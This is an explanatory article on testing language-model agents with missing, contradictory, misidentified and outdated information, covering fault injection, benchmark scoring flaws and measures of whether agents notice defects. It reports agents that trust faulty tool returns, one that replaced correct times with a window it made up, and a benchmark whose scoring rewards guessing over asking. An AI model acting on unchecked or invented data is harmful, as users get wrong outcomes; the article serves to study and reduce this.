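# Testing language-model agents with missing, contradictory and outdated information

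## What do tests with complete and consistent information leave out?

A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal in several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool can be a database query, a web search, a payment function or a command line. After a user makes a request, the model writes a call to a tool with its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and sends back data or an error message, called the tool return. The model reads the return, then makes another call, asks the user a question or gives a final answer. The harness also assembles the text that the model reads at each step and determines when this loop stops.

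An agent's context is all the text the model can read when it chooses a step: the user's request, the operator's standing rules, tool outputs, documents and memory from earlier sessions. An error in any of these can lead to a wrong action several steps later, when the faulty line is far back in the context. Most agent tests don't cover such errors, because they supply every fact the task needs and those facts are consistent and current.

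### Kinds of defect

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund. The context can fail the agent in at least five ways.

| Defect | What is wrong | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A fact that the task needs is absent | The customer gives no order number |
| Ambiguous | The context fits several readings that call for different actions | The customer writes "the lamp" and has bought two |
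| Contradictory | Two sources disagree, and both cannot be right | The shop's record shows the parcel as delivered, the carrier's as lost |
| Misidentified | The context ties a fact to the wrong person or thing | The record belongs to another customer of the same name |
| Outdated | A fact was true once and no longer is | Stored memory holds a bank card that the customer has since cancelled |

Context with any of these defects is degraded context. The categories partly overlap. An old card number is also a contradiction when it appears beside a new one, but looks fine on its own. The right response varies too, even within a row. The agent may be able to look up a missing order number, but only the customer knows which lamp they mean. Misidentification is a failure of entity resolution, which is deciding which records refer to the same person, company or thing.

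It also matters whether the defect leaves any sign. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted faults in the tools of working agents and grouped them by visibility. A timeout or an "unknown argument" message is a visible fault because the agent only has to read the error. In the silent fault, the call succeeded and returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. A query that reports success but returns only the first page of invoices is also silent, and it makes the agent's revenue total too low.

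Kraishan separately scored three things that a single success rate combines: whether the agent treated the return as a problem, whether its next action differed from the one that failed, and whether the task reached the same outcome as the same model's run without the fault. Noticing means treating information as absent, doubtful or in conflict, either in words or by an action such as a fresh check. Recovery means reaching the correct result despite the defect. Either can happen without the other. An agent can remark that a price looks stale and buy anyway, or it can repeat a query out of habit and get the right value without having doubted the first one. Kraishan points out that an agent that never saw the problem needs a different repair from one that saw it but could not get around it, yet an ordinary score records the same failure for both.

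Researchers on question answering had already faced a simpler version of this problem. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to a reading-comprehension test. Crowd workers wrote these questions to resemble answerable ones, and a strong system of the time fell from 86% to 66% on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. In 2020 Min and colleagues released AmbigQA, for which annotators examined questions people had typed into a search engine and found more than half of them ambiguous. Both datasets test a single reply to a fixed text. An agent has the advantage that it can look for the missing fact, but it can also act on a guess, for example by cancelling a flight.

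### How two benchmarks keep their tasks clean

Tests with complete and consistent information are useful because a task with exactly one right outcome is easy to grade and its result is hard to dispute. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that such tasks take work to create. In their benchmark, an agent serves a customer of a retail shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), with another language model playing the customer. After the conversation, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated goal state and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise.

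This works only if the goal state is unique. If an instruction leaves out the payment method, the simulated customer may name a different one in each trial, which changes the final database. So the benchmark's developers ran an agent on each instruction, studied the transcript and reworded the instruction, repeating this until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success. They also started from the simplest database designs they could, partly to keep the components consistent with one another. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the resulting database as intentionally much simpler than real business software.

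τ-bench does test some kinds of missing information. The agent must ask the customer for details, and it must refuse requests that break the airline's rules. A correct refusal can earn the full reward because the database stays free of the forbidden change. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also call tools. But in τ-bench the customer's instructions determine the correct answer, and the agent refuses because a written rule requires it to, not because the records are in doubt. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent followed the required steps. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can skip getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still score 1.

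The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is harder to classify because it nominally includes degraded tasks. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to abstain among the things it evaluates. In a summary for lay readers, Patil and colleagues report that top models still struggle to decide when not to act. The multi-turn part has 800 items in four categories of 200. Two categories supply everything the task needs. A third removes a value from one of the user's messages, and the fourth removes a function that one turn needs. BFCL officially defines the correct response on that turn as a request for clarification, or some other reply in words, with no tool call.

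Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, read the scoring code and found that the checker skips this turn because the reference list of calls for it is empty, which leaves nothing to compare. In one item, the user orders 100 shares at $150 but does not name the stock. An agent that asks for the name gets no credit, and the script supplies it on the next turn whether or not the agent asked. If the agent then asks again to confirm, the scripted user does not answer, the turn contains no call, and the item fails. When instructed not to ask questions, gpt-5.4 guessed the symbol PROM on the incomplete turn. The simulator rejected the order, nothing changed, and the item passed.

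The leaderboard's maintainers merged a check for this turn on 31 October 2024 and removed it eight days later, explaining that they would assess whether the model performs correctly once the information arrives. That is defensible, and a bad guess can still fail the item if it causes an error in a later turn, but it doesn't test whether the model notices that information is missing. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) counts 203 turns in these two categories that "reward asking for information", which is hard to reconcile with a checker that skips them. Liu and Han trace the skip to a specific line of the code, and their account is more convincing.

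The skip changes how one should read the published scores. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 61.0% on the complete items and 35.5% on those with a missing value. Reckless guessing may not explain all of that 25.5-point gap. Liu and Han tested seven other models and looked at items that the model failed even though it had rightly held back. Half of these failed on a later turn because the model carried out the work differently from the reference, 28% had failed before the incomplete turn came up, and 18% failed on a later turn where the model wrote text without calling a tool.

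Liu and Han then used the benchmark's own items to score the decision whether to act. Nearly every incomplete item has a complete counterpart, so they took 223 such pairs and recorded whether the model attempted a call that changes something, such as an order or a file write. Decision accuracy averages how often the model acts when the information is present and how often it holds back when it is missing. An agent that always acts scores 50%, as does one that never acts. gpt-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, giving it a decision accuracy of 80.7%, the best of the seven models. The official score on the same incomplete items ranked it sixth. Its lead is uncertain, since it came first in 77.8% of statistical resamples and the next five models lie within 2.7 points of one another, but the mismatch with the official ranking is much larger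 than this uncertainty.

The instruction not to ask raised gpt-5.4's official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but left its decision accuracy roughly unchanged (+1.1 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +4.8). More than half of the newly passed items passed because the model carried on after getting its answer, where it had previously gone silent, so the gain is not simply a reward for guessing. Still, a developer who tuned a model on this score would have reason to discourage questions. To measure how much a user who replies would help, Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who answers proposals, and the models that ask gained up to four points.

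Clean data also removes the benefit of checking. Neither benchmark penalises an extra lookup, but if the records are always consistent and current, a second lookup never reveals anything new. An agent that accepts every result without checking does as well as one that checks, and finishes sooner.

### The arithmetic of the blind spot

Success in real use is an average over conditions. If condition *c* makes up a share *p(c)* of the cases and the agent succeeds in a fraction *s(c)* of them, then

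overall success = Σ *p(c)* × *s(c)*.

A clean test measures only one of the success rates *s(c)*, the one for complete and consistent information. If a hypothetical agent succeeds in 95% of clean cases and 40% of degraded ones, and a fifth of all cases are degraded, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. Someone who knows only the 95% and the share of degraded cases can conclude that the overall rate is between 76%, if the agent fails every degraded case, and 96%, if it fails none.

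Degraded cases can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A second invented agent that scores 90% on clean cases and 70% on degraded ones reaches 86% overall and beats the first, although a clean test ranks it lower. The two tie when one case in seven is degraded, so a clean test picks the worse agent whenever the share is higher than that. Real models can differ in this way. On the complete versions of the items in Liu and Han's pairs, Qwen3.6-27B finished 77.5% by the official score and gpt-5.4 only 39.1%. On the incomplete versions, gpt-5.4 held back far more often, 78.0% of the time against 56.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. These percentages measure different things, so they should not be combined in a weighted average. To use the formula, a tester has to decide what counts as success when the right move is a question or a refusal, and has to know how common each defect is.

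### A game with several disturbances at once

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tried to measure some of the other terms with a game. The agent moves on a square grid, must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, and sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Up to 20% of those cells can be misread. Moves sometimes fail, hazards spread, and some tiles follow rules the agent isn't told. The rules of the environment shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another cell every 50, and after 100 steps its actions can become less reliable or require more energy. It can use energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden cells.

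Five models played 50 random games on each of three grid sizes, with all disturbances active. These are the shares of games they won:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half of its games at any grid size. The order of the models changes with grid size, as the paper emphasises, but this could be chance. With 50 games, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro leads by a single game on the smallest grid. The differences in behaviour are easier to believe. Qwen3 spent its early steps, and most of its energy, interacting with tiles whose effects it did not know, while GPT-5 mini used more of its early steps for scanning and measuring than the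 other leading models did.

It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the disturbances, because the table has no results for the same games with all of them switched off. One experiment varied each disturbance with the others off, but it used five games per setting, so a single game changes the result by 20 percentage points. Some of its curves are also odd. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was forcibly moved to another cell every ten steps. Some losses may be bad luck, because the default map contains only two of the three key fragments needed for the door. The third has to come from a rule tile, which yields a key at most half the time, or from a hidden cell.

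The agent in the game also gets instructions warning that observations may be noisy and that the world may change, and it can read a log of failed moves and shifts in the environment. Most of the disturbances are therefore visible to it, so the study is better evidence of how agents act when they have been warned of uncertainty than of whether they notice a defect nobody has mentioned.

### Long context is a separate problem

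Agents also do worse when the context is longer. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept 15 office-type tasks fixed and enlarged the environment around them, with more courses and emails and bigger tables. The facts needed for the tasks were always available. GPT-5.2, at its medium reasoning setting, completed 72.0% of the tasks when reading the relevant environment took about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 21.3% when it took about 256,000. A bigger environment also means more facts to combine, so length alone may not explain the whole drop.

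A tester who adds a contradicting document to a task also lengthens the context, and some of the drop in performance may come from the added length. Length can also leave an agent with missing information, as happened when Zeng and colleagues cut the oldest text from transcripts that outgrew a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5, whose window holds 200,000 tokens, fell from 96.0% to 14.7% over the same range, and the 14.7% reflects both the length and the missing text.

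## How is a clean task turned into a degraded one?

To see how a defect affects an agent, a tester takes a task that the agent already solves and plants one known defect in the task, a tool return or stored memory. This is called injection. It differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in text that the agent will read. Because the tester planted the defect, they know the truth, what the agent read instead and what it should have done.

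An invented refund task can show the steps. A shop refunds an item if the item comes back within 30 days of delivery. On 20 June a customer named Anna Berg writes that she has returned her kettle and would like her money. The agent looks up her order and reads this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Order | 4471 |
| Customer | Anna Berg, customer number 208 |
| Item | Kettle, red, $60 |
| Ordered | 10 May |
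| Delivered | 2 June |
| Return received | 18 June |
| Record last updated | 18 June |

The kettle came back 16 days after delivery, so the agent should pay $60.

### Choosing the task and the field

The agent should solve the clean task reliably, because a failure on the degraded version means little if the agent also fails the original. The task also needs a step where a defect can affect the result. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, falsified order records in the retail part of τ²-bench. They could use only 53 of its 114 tasks, because the reference solution had to look up an order and then take at least one more step, and the clean record could not already conflict with what the customer believed. With this filtering, the drop in performance on the selected tasks may not match the drop on the whole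 benchmark.

Next, the tester looks for a field that the right action depends on, by asking whether the agent should act differently if that field had another value. In the refund task, the delivery date, the return date and the customer all matter, but the colour of the kettle doesn't. Xu and colleagues chose the payment method's identifier and the order's status, which determines what the shop's policy allows.

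This step is easy to get wrong, because the answer can sometimes be worked out from other fields. If Anna had ordered the kettle on 30 May, deleting the delivery date would not hide the answer. The kettle cannot have arrived before she ordered it, so she must have returned it within 19 days of delivery. With an order date of 10 May, 39 days before the return, the remaining fields are not enough to determine the answer.

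### Planting the defect

Here are four degraded versions of the refund task, with the correct behaviour when the agent can still find the truth and when it can't.

| Defect | What the agent reads | If it can find the truth | If it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The delivery date is blank | Get the date from the carrier's tracking tool, then pay | Say that the date is missing, pay nothing and pass the case to staff |
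| Contradictory | The shop's record shows the return as received, the carrier's shows it as in transit | Check the warehouse's scan log, then pay | Report both statuses and leave the decision to staff |
| Misidentified | A search by name finds two Anna Bergs and opens the first, whose kettle came back after 47 days | Use the customer number in the request to open the right record, then pay | Ask the customer for her order number |
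| Outdated | A cached copy of the record from 10 June shows no return | Fetch the live record, then pay | Say that the copy dates from 10 June and that a later return may be missing from it |

For each version, the tester must decide whether to leave the underlying source correct. Xu and colleagues edited only the text that the tool returned, so the database and all other tools kept the true values. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, did the same with a program that runs the real tool, edits its output and logs both versions. This leaves the agent a way to discover the error, and a wrong answer cannot be an accurate report of what the database holds. If the tester instead changed the delivery date in the database and every other source, all tools would agree on the new date, and the result would be another clean task with a different right answer.

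In the refund task, the tester edits the carrier's status before it reaches the agent and doesn't change the carrier's database. The cached copy was accurate on 10 June, and the live record is still correct. For the misidentified version, the tester adds a second Anna Berg to the database, which changes the source without making anything in it false. If the agent isn't supposed to be able to find the truth, the tester also has to remove the other ways of finding it, for example by removing the delivery date from the carrier's tool.

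A silent fault also has to look normal. Xu and colleagues replaced each order status only with another of the seven legal values. That isn't quite enough, because a record can be legal in every field and still make no sense as a whole, such as an order marked as cancelled that also has a delivery date. So they measured how surprising each return was to a language model, Qwen3-8B, that had seen only the tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs and outputs. For a return *x* of *n* tokens, the surprisal per token is

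S(x) = −(1/n) log P(x | schema).

Replacing the record with an error message raised this number in all 53 cases. A false status raised it in 25 of 46 cases and a false payment identifier in 18 of 37. Both rates are about half, as expected if the edits left no trace in the record's form. A stronger model might still detect a trace that this small one missed.

The tester then applies the 30-day rule to the altered context to check whether the defect changes the decision. The true record leads to a refund, the other Anna Berg's record leads to a refusal, and a record without a delivery date leads to neither. If the rule still leads to a refund after the alteration, the defect is harmless and the test doesn't measure how the agent handles it.

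A careless agent can pass a test even when the defect matters. An agent that ignores the blank date and pays Anna leaves the database in the correct state by luck. The tester can catch this by adding a second order whose true delivery date was 2 May. That item came back after 47 days, so the agent should refuse, and an agent that always pays gets one order right and one wrong. Tests with contradictory records also need to vary which record is correct. If the shop's record is always correct, an agent that never looks at the carrier's record gets full marks.

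### Writing down the correct behaviour

A tester may believe that the agent can find the truth when the tool it needs returns nothing useful. The safest check is to use a script to run the steps that should lead to the truth. Tao and Yin did this for their 131 tasks, and 119 passed. The tester then writes down the correct behaviour before any agent runs. This may be to look again, ask, give a qualified answer or abstain (decline to answer or act because the information does not settle the matter).

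A degraded task may have several acceptable answers. If the delivery date is gone from every source, the agent could pass the case to staff or ask Anna for the delivery slip, depending on whether the shop accepts slips as proof. The operator's rules should state whether it does, and the tester should add that rule if it is missing. Otherwise two careful agents can get different scores because they guessed differently about what the shop wanted. Listing the acceptable answers in advance also keeps the tester from accepting whatever a favoured model did.

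Each version also needs some sign that a careful agent could act on. For the cached record, the signs are the date of the last update and Anna's statement that she has returned the kettle. If the tester removed both, only an agent that fetched every record twice would find the error, and the test would mostly measure whether agents do that.

### When the defect appears and whether it lasts

The tester has to decide how long a defect lasts, because this changes what the task tests. If only the first lookup returns an outdated cached copy, an agent that repeats the call for any reason gets the current data, but if every lookup returns it, the agent needs another tool or source. Kraishan let each fault appear once, on the first suitable call after about half of the user's turns. The faults appeared early, at a median of step 3 in tasks whose reference solutions took a median of 7 calls. *When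 Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used fixed rules for repeated calls, under which a timeout clears half the time and a permission error never clears.

A defect in a tool reaches only the agents that call it. In Kraishan's study, altered values appeared in 97% of the trials meant to contain them, but removing a tool took effect in only 71%, because the agents in the remaining trials never tried to use it. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, agents never encountered the planted fault in 118 of 2,100 runs. Without a log of what each agent received, these runs look like successful recoveries or unexplained failures.

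Kraishan excluded the runs in which the fault never appeared. This makes sense for estimating a fault's effect, but it can distort a comparison between agents. When an agent goes straight to the carrier's tool, it never reads the altered shop record, so that run is excluded, and the agent's remaining runs may be unusual. For this reason, Tao and Yin warn that their rates among exposed runs do not rank agents on a common set of cases. A tester can report results both for all runs and for those in which the agent encountered the defect.

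### The controls

The basic control is the paired run, in which the same agent does the same task twice and only the injected defect differs. Pairing keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison and allows a simple significance test. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used pairing for a related question, whether an added advisory helps agents on workflows with silent faults. The study ran each of 80 workflows with and without the advisory, in random order, and compared the results with McNemar's exact test.

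McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose two runs have different outcomes. Suppose that in 100 pairs the agent succeeds in both runs 70 times and fails in both 15 times. In 12 pairs it succeeds only on the clean task, and in 3 only on the degraded one. If the defect had no effect, each of these 15 differences would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then be 3.5%. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so a tester who uses the same task several times has to group its pairs together, as *Outcome Monitors* did when it pooled results from four models tested on the same workflows.

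Each task needs more than one clean run, because agents vary between runs. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester with a single clean run could blame the defect for differences that would have appeared without it.

Another control is a defect that doesn't affect the refund. The tester can delete the kettle's colour, make the shop and the carrier list different weights for the parcel, attach the wrong driver's name to the delivery, or serve a cached copy made on 19 June, after the record last changed. The agent should still pay $60. If it refuses because the colour is missing, its caution on the other versions is probably a reaction to any blank field, and is little evidence that it understood what the refund depends on.

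Finally, the test needs tasks where asking a question would be wrong. Anna might leave out her order number when her account holds only one order, so a question would waste her time. Or the agent might process refunds overnight, when nobody can reply and a question would stop the work. These tasks are needed to catch an agent that asks about everything, because such an agent does well on the versions where the customer has to supply a missing fact.

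### Counting the runs

For each order, the refund test has 14 versions:

| Version | Number per order |
|---|---|
| Clean task | 1 |
| Four defects, truth can be found | 4 |
| Four defects, truth cannot be found | 4 |
| Harmless defects, one of each kind | 4 |
| Complete task that tempts the agent to ask | 1 |
| Total | 14 |

Testing one agent on 14 versions of each of 20 orders, with five runs per version, takes 14 × 20 × 5 = 1,400 runs. Three agents need 4,200 runs, or 8,400 if each is tested both with and without an instruction to check its sources. The right answer should be a refusal for half of the orders. The tester has to repeat the check that the defect matters for those orders, because a cached copy that doesn't show the return leads to a refusal, which is already the right answer if the item came back late.

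Each agent then has 100 runs per defect in which it can find the correct information. If all runs were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. But runs of the same order resemble one another. If the five runs of each order always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent results, and the standard error would be 11 points. Adding orders therefore improves precision more than adding repeats, although each new order takes more work to build.

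### Fault injection and chaos engineering

Engineers developed this method for ordinary software. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) traces it to a 1990 paper by Arlat and colleagues on injecting faults to test dependable computer systems. Netflix later applied the idea to its live video service with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random. The company announced the program's release in July 2012, according to *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017).

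The practice became known as chaos engineering, and its experiments follow a fixed pattern. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), engineers first choose a measurement that describes the system's normal operation, or steady state. Netflix uses the number of videos started per second. The engineers then hypothesize, for example, that losing one server will not change this number, and compare a control phase with an experimental phase in which they cause the disturbance. In the refund test, the clean runs are the control phase and the success rate is the steady-state measurement.

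One of the four principles in Netflix's paper *Chaos Engineering* (2017) is to run experiments in production, on the system real customers use. Agent tests usually run in a simulated environment instead, where a wrong refund costs nothing. Even software engineers seem hesitant to experiment in production. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found that fewer sources discussed production experiments than steady states and hypotheses.

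A chaos engineer's hypothesis is that the output will stay the same. That is also the right result for an agent that can still find the truth, but an agent that can't should ask a question or refer the case instead of giving a refund. The online manifesto *Principles of Chaos Engineering* tells engineers to measure the system's output, not its internal attributes. Kraishan points out that conventional software has no awareness to measure, whereas an agent's words can show whether it doubted a return.

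### ReliabilityBench: faults at random

Gupta's benchmark applies the Chaos Monkey approach to agents by making tool calls fail at random. It has 20 tasks across four simulated settings, in which agents schedule meetings, book flights, handle support tickets and place shop orders. A program checks the final state. At the fault level Gupta tested, 17.5% of calls go wrong. Of these faults, 25% are timeouts, 25% are rate limits (refusals because the agent has called too often), 20% are partial responses, 15% are schema changes and 15% are stale data.

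Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds written reflection after failures. One experiment ran 80 episodes under each fault condition. The agents passed 79 with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but they led to only two more failures than the mixture, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schema changes and stale data appeared only in the mixture, so these results don't show how agents cope with either one.

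Under fault injection, success fell by 7.5 points for ReAct and by 10 for Reflexion. These drops are hard to reconcile with 77 passes out of 80 under mixed faults, unless they come partly from the reworded requests that Gupta tested in the same experiment. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta sees this as a sign that simpler designs are more robust, but the numbers are small and cover only explicit errors, not silent faults.

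Random faults resemble real outages, but they are a weak test of any single defect. If each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, an agent that makes four calls meets none in 0.825⁴ = 46% of its episodes, yet each of these episodes counts as a success under faults if the agent finishes the task. Agents that make more calls also meet more faults, so two agents with the same success rate may have faced different numbers of faults.

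### ToolMaze: faults at a fixed place

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) object to random placement for similar reasons. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, fixes in advance which tool fails and what it returns, so every model gets the same faulty response. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has one clean version and four faulty ones, which makes 2,000 versions in total. The fault is either visible or silent (ToolMaze calls these explicit and implicit), and either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

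The agent should repeat the call after a transient fault and switch to another tool after a permanent one. In the quarter of tasks that are simple chains with no substitute tools, it should instead stop and report a permanent fault. In tasks with several possible routes, the fault affects whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

A language model wrote ToolMaze's implicit faults. Each fault had to change fields that later steps use, and the error had to be obvious by common sense, without outside verification. Examples are a negative number of items, a total of 10 beside a list of two items, and Tokyo's weather in response to a question about Beijing. The outdated refund record would not qualify, because nothing in it is impossible. ToolMaze therefore tests whether agents notice absurd tool results, which should be easier than finding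 a plausible error by comparing sources.

Nine models did the tasks with a standard prompt and again with a prompt that warned of tool failures. This table gives the success rates of five of them, in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the result with the warning.

| Model | Clean | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
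| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 → 71.3 | 34.8 → 46.8 | 12.0 → 25.5 | 9.8 → 19.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 → 66.3 | 32.5 → 37.0 | 8.0 → 14.8 | 8.5 → 17.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |

With 400 tasks per cell, the standard error is at most 2.5 points, so the drop in performance under implicit faults is far too large to be chance. The results for transient faults are the most striking, because repeating the call would have returned the correct data. On the 100 simple chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt completed 87 tasks when they were clean and none when they had an implicit transient fault.

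Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to excessive trust in tool outputs. That is probably the main cause when faults are implicit, but the prompts also matter. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every sub-task and does not mention stopping. The warning tells it to check whether returned data are coherent, and to stop and report when no tool can do a required step. On simple chains with an explicit permanent error, where stopping is the only correct response, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 9% to 60%. An error message is hard to overlook, so much of that gain must come from the instruction to stop. The rise from 6.8% to 43.3% on implicit transient faults is better evidence that a warning helps a model notice faults.

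In one transcript that Zhu and colleagues describe, the model recognised that a tool's data were corrupt but still called the next tool in the chain, which the task counts as a failure.

The experiment also lacks a control. The paper describes using the warning only on the faulty versions, so we can't tell from the results how often a warned agent stops or repeats calls when the data are sound. Some of the gain could come with unnecessary stops and repeated calls on sound data.

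Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success on clean tasks rose by 17.85 points, but the share of faults from which the agent recovered rose by only 4.88. These results show that a high score on clean tasks is a poor guide to recovery. Zhu and colleagues take them as proof that recovery is a separate ability that scaling does not address, but six models from several developers, trained in different ways, are too few to prove that.

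Agents passed 77 times out of 80 under Gupta's mixed faults, but the table above shows success rates below 13% for ToolMaze's implicit faults under the standard prompt. Most of this difference probably comes from how the benchmarks were built. Many of Gupta's episodes contain no fault, and half of the faults are explicit errors that usually clear when the agent tries again. In ToolMaze, the fault is on the agent's path and alters data that later steps need.

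## How can a test tell whether the agent noticed?

A final success rate is a poor measure of noticing, because an agent can miss a defect and still succeed. In *RITE* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues planted false values in workflows from an e-commerce business. In one case, the true average watch time was 64 seconds and the false one was 77. Both exceed the workflow's 60-second threshold, so the error did not change the result. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from datasheets, calls a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the output check but reaches its answer by a defective process.

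An agent can also notice a defect and still fail the task. When the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment remarked on a problem and called the source of the false value again, they failed about a third of the time. *Outcome Monitors* tested whether a warning would be enough. When a program attached a warning to suspicious tool returns and listed other tools to try, four models' completion rate on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate control, the same warning without the list of tools produced no measurable gain.

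An agent can even correct a false value without doubting it. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, Qwen3.6-35B had to judge the mood of the last viewer comment in a live stream, and the planted error had shifted the stream's start and end times by 140 seconds. The next call failed because the request also lacked an identifier. The model rebuilt the request to add the identifier and happened to restore the correct times. Later it replaced them with a ten-minute window it had made up and picked the wrong comment. In a log of its calls, the rebuilt request looks like a check of the false times, but the model was fixing the missing identifier.

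### Six separate measures

A test can separate these cases by recording six things. The examples use the version of the refund task where the agent reads a record cached before Anna's return.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Whether the defect reached the agent's context | The log shows that the agent received the copy from 10 June |
| Noticing | Whether the agent treated the information as absent, doubtful or in conflict | It writes that the copy may be older than the return |
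| Checking | Whether it looked for evidence that could settle the matter | It fetches the live record |
| Changed plan | Whether its next action differs from the one that the defect undermined | It fetches another record and does not refuse the refund |
| Recovery | Whether it reached the correct result despite the defect | It pays $60 |
| False alarm | Whether it reported a problem when the information was sound | On the clean task, it tells Anna that her record looks out of date |

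A test should measure noticing as a share of the runs in which the agent encountered the defect, and false alarms as a share of the runs in which the information was sound.

Zhang and colleagues show how much agents can lose between these stages. They gave ten models the same 167 recorded histories and let each model carry on from there. Each history had three versions, ending with a correct value, a plausible false value or an error message. Calling the source again never returned the false value, so every agent had a way to recover.

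The models completed 71.6% to 82.7% of the tasks with the correct value and 27.7% to 40.3% with the false one. With the false value, they noticed the problem in only 20.8% to 33.6% of runs. They called the source again in 147 of 1,575 runs, or 9%. Of those calls, 87 returned the correct value and 60 returned something that matched neither value. Agents that noticed the problem succeeded 65.5% of the time if they also called the source again, and 38.7% if they didn't.

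Checking is the easiest stage to measure automatically, because the harness logs every tool call. But the detector in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* flags only runs that never used the cross-checking tools, so it misses an agent that uses them on the wrong document.

### Kraishan's experiment

Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families were each represented by a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an instruct model, which answers directly. Every model did every task twice under each of five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silently altered value. These 1,440 trials were followed by 480 that tested an added instruction on the Claude pair, for a total of 1,920.

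Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated a tool return as a problem. This judge received one call, its return and what the agent wrote next, but no label showing whether the trial contained a fault. In trials without a planned fault, the call came from the middle of the task. The table leaves out trials in which the planned fault never appeared.

| Condition | Noticed a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Called one tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
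|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the visible faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. The three visible faults call for different responses (try again, find another tool, rewrite the call), but agents noticed them at rates within half a percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content the tool returns. The timeout and the altered value make the fairest comparison because both appeared at a median of step 2, and the rates at which agents noticed them differ by 33 percentage points.

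The false-alarm rate of 26.8% comes from the 306 clean trials in which the call the judge read had succeeded. The simulated environments also produce genuine errors, such as a failed login, and agents acknowledged those 90% of the time. Kraishan rightly doesn't count these acknowledgments as false alarms. Some of the false alarms may still be agents commenting on a genuine error from an earlier step.

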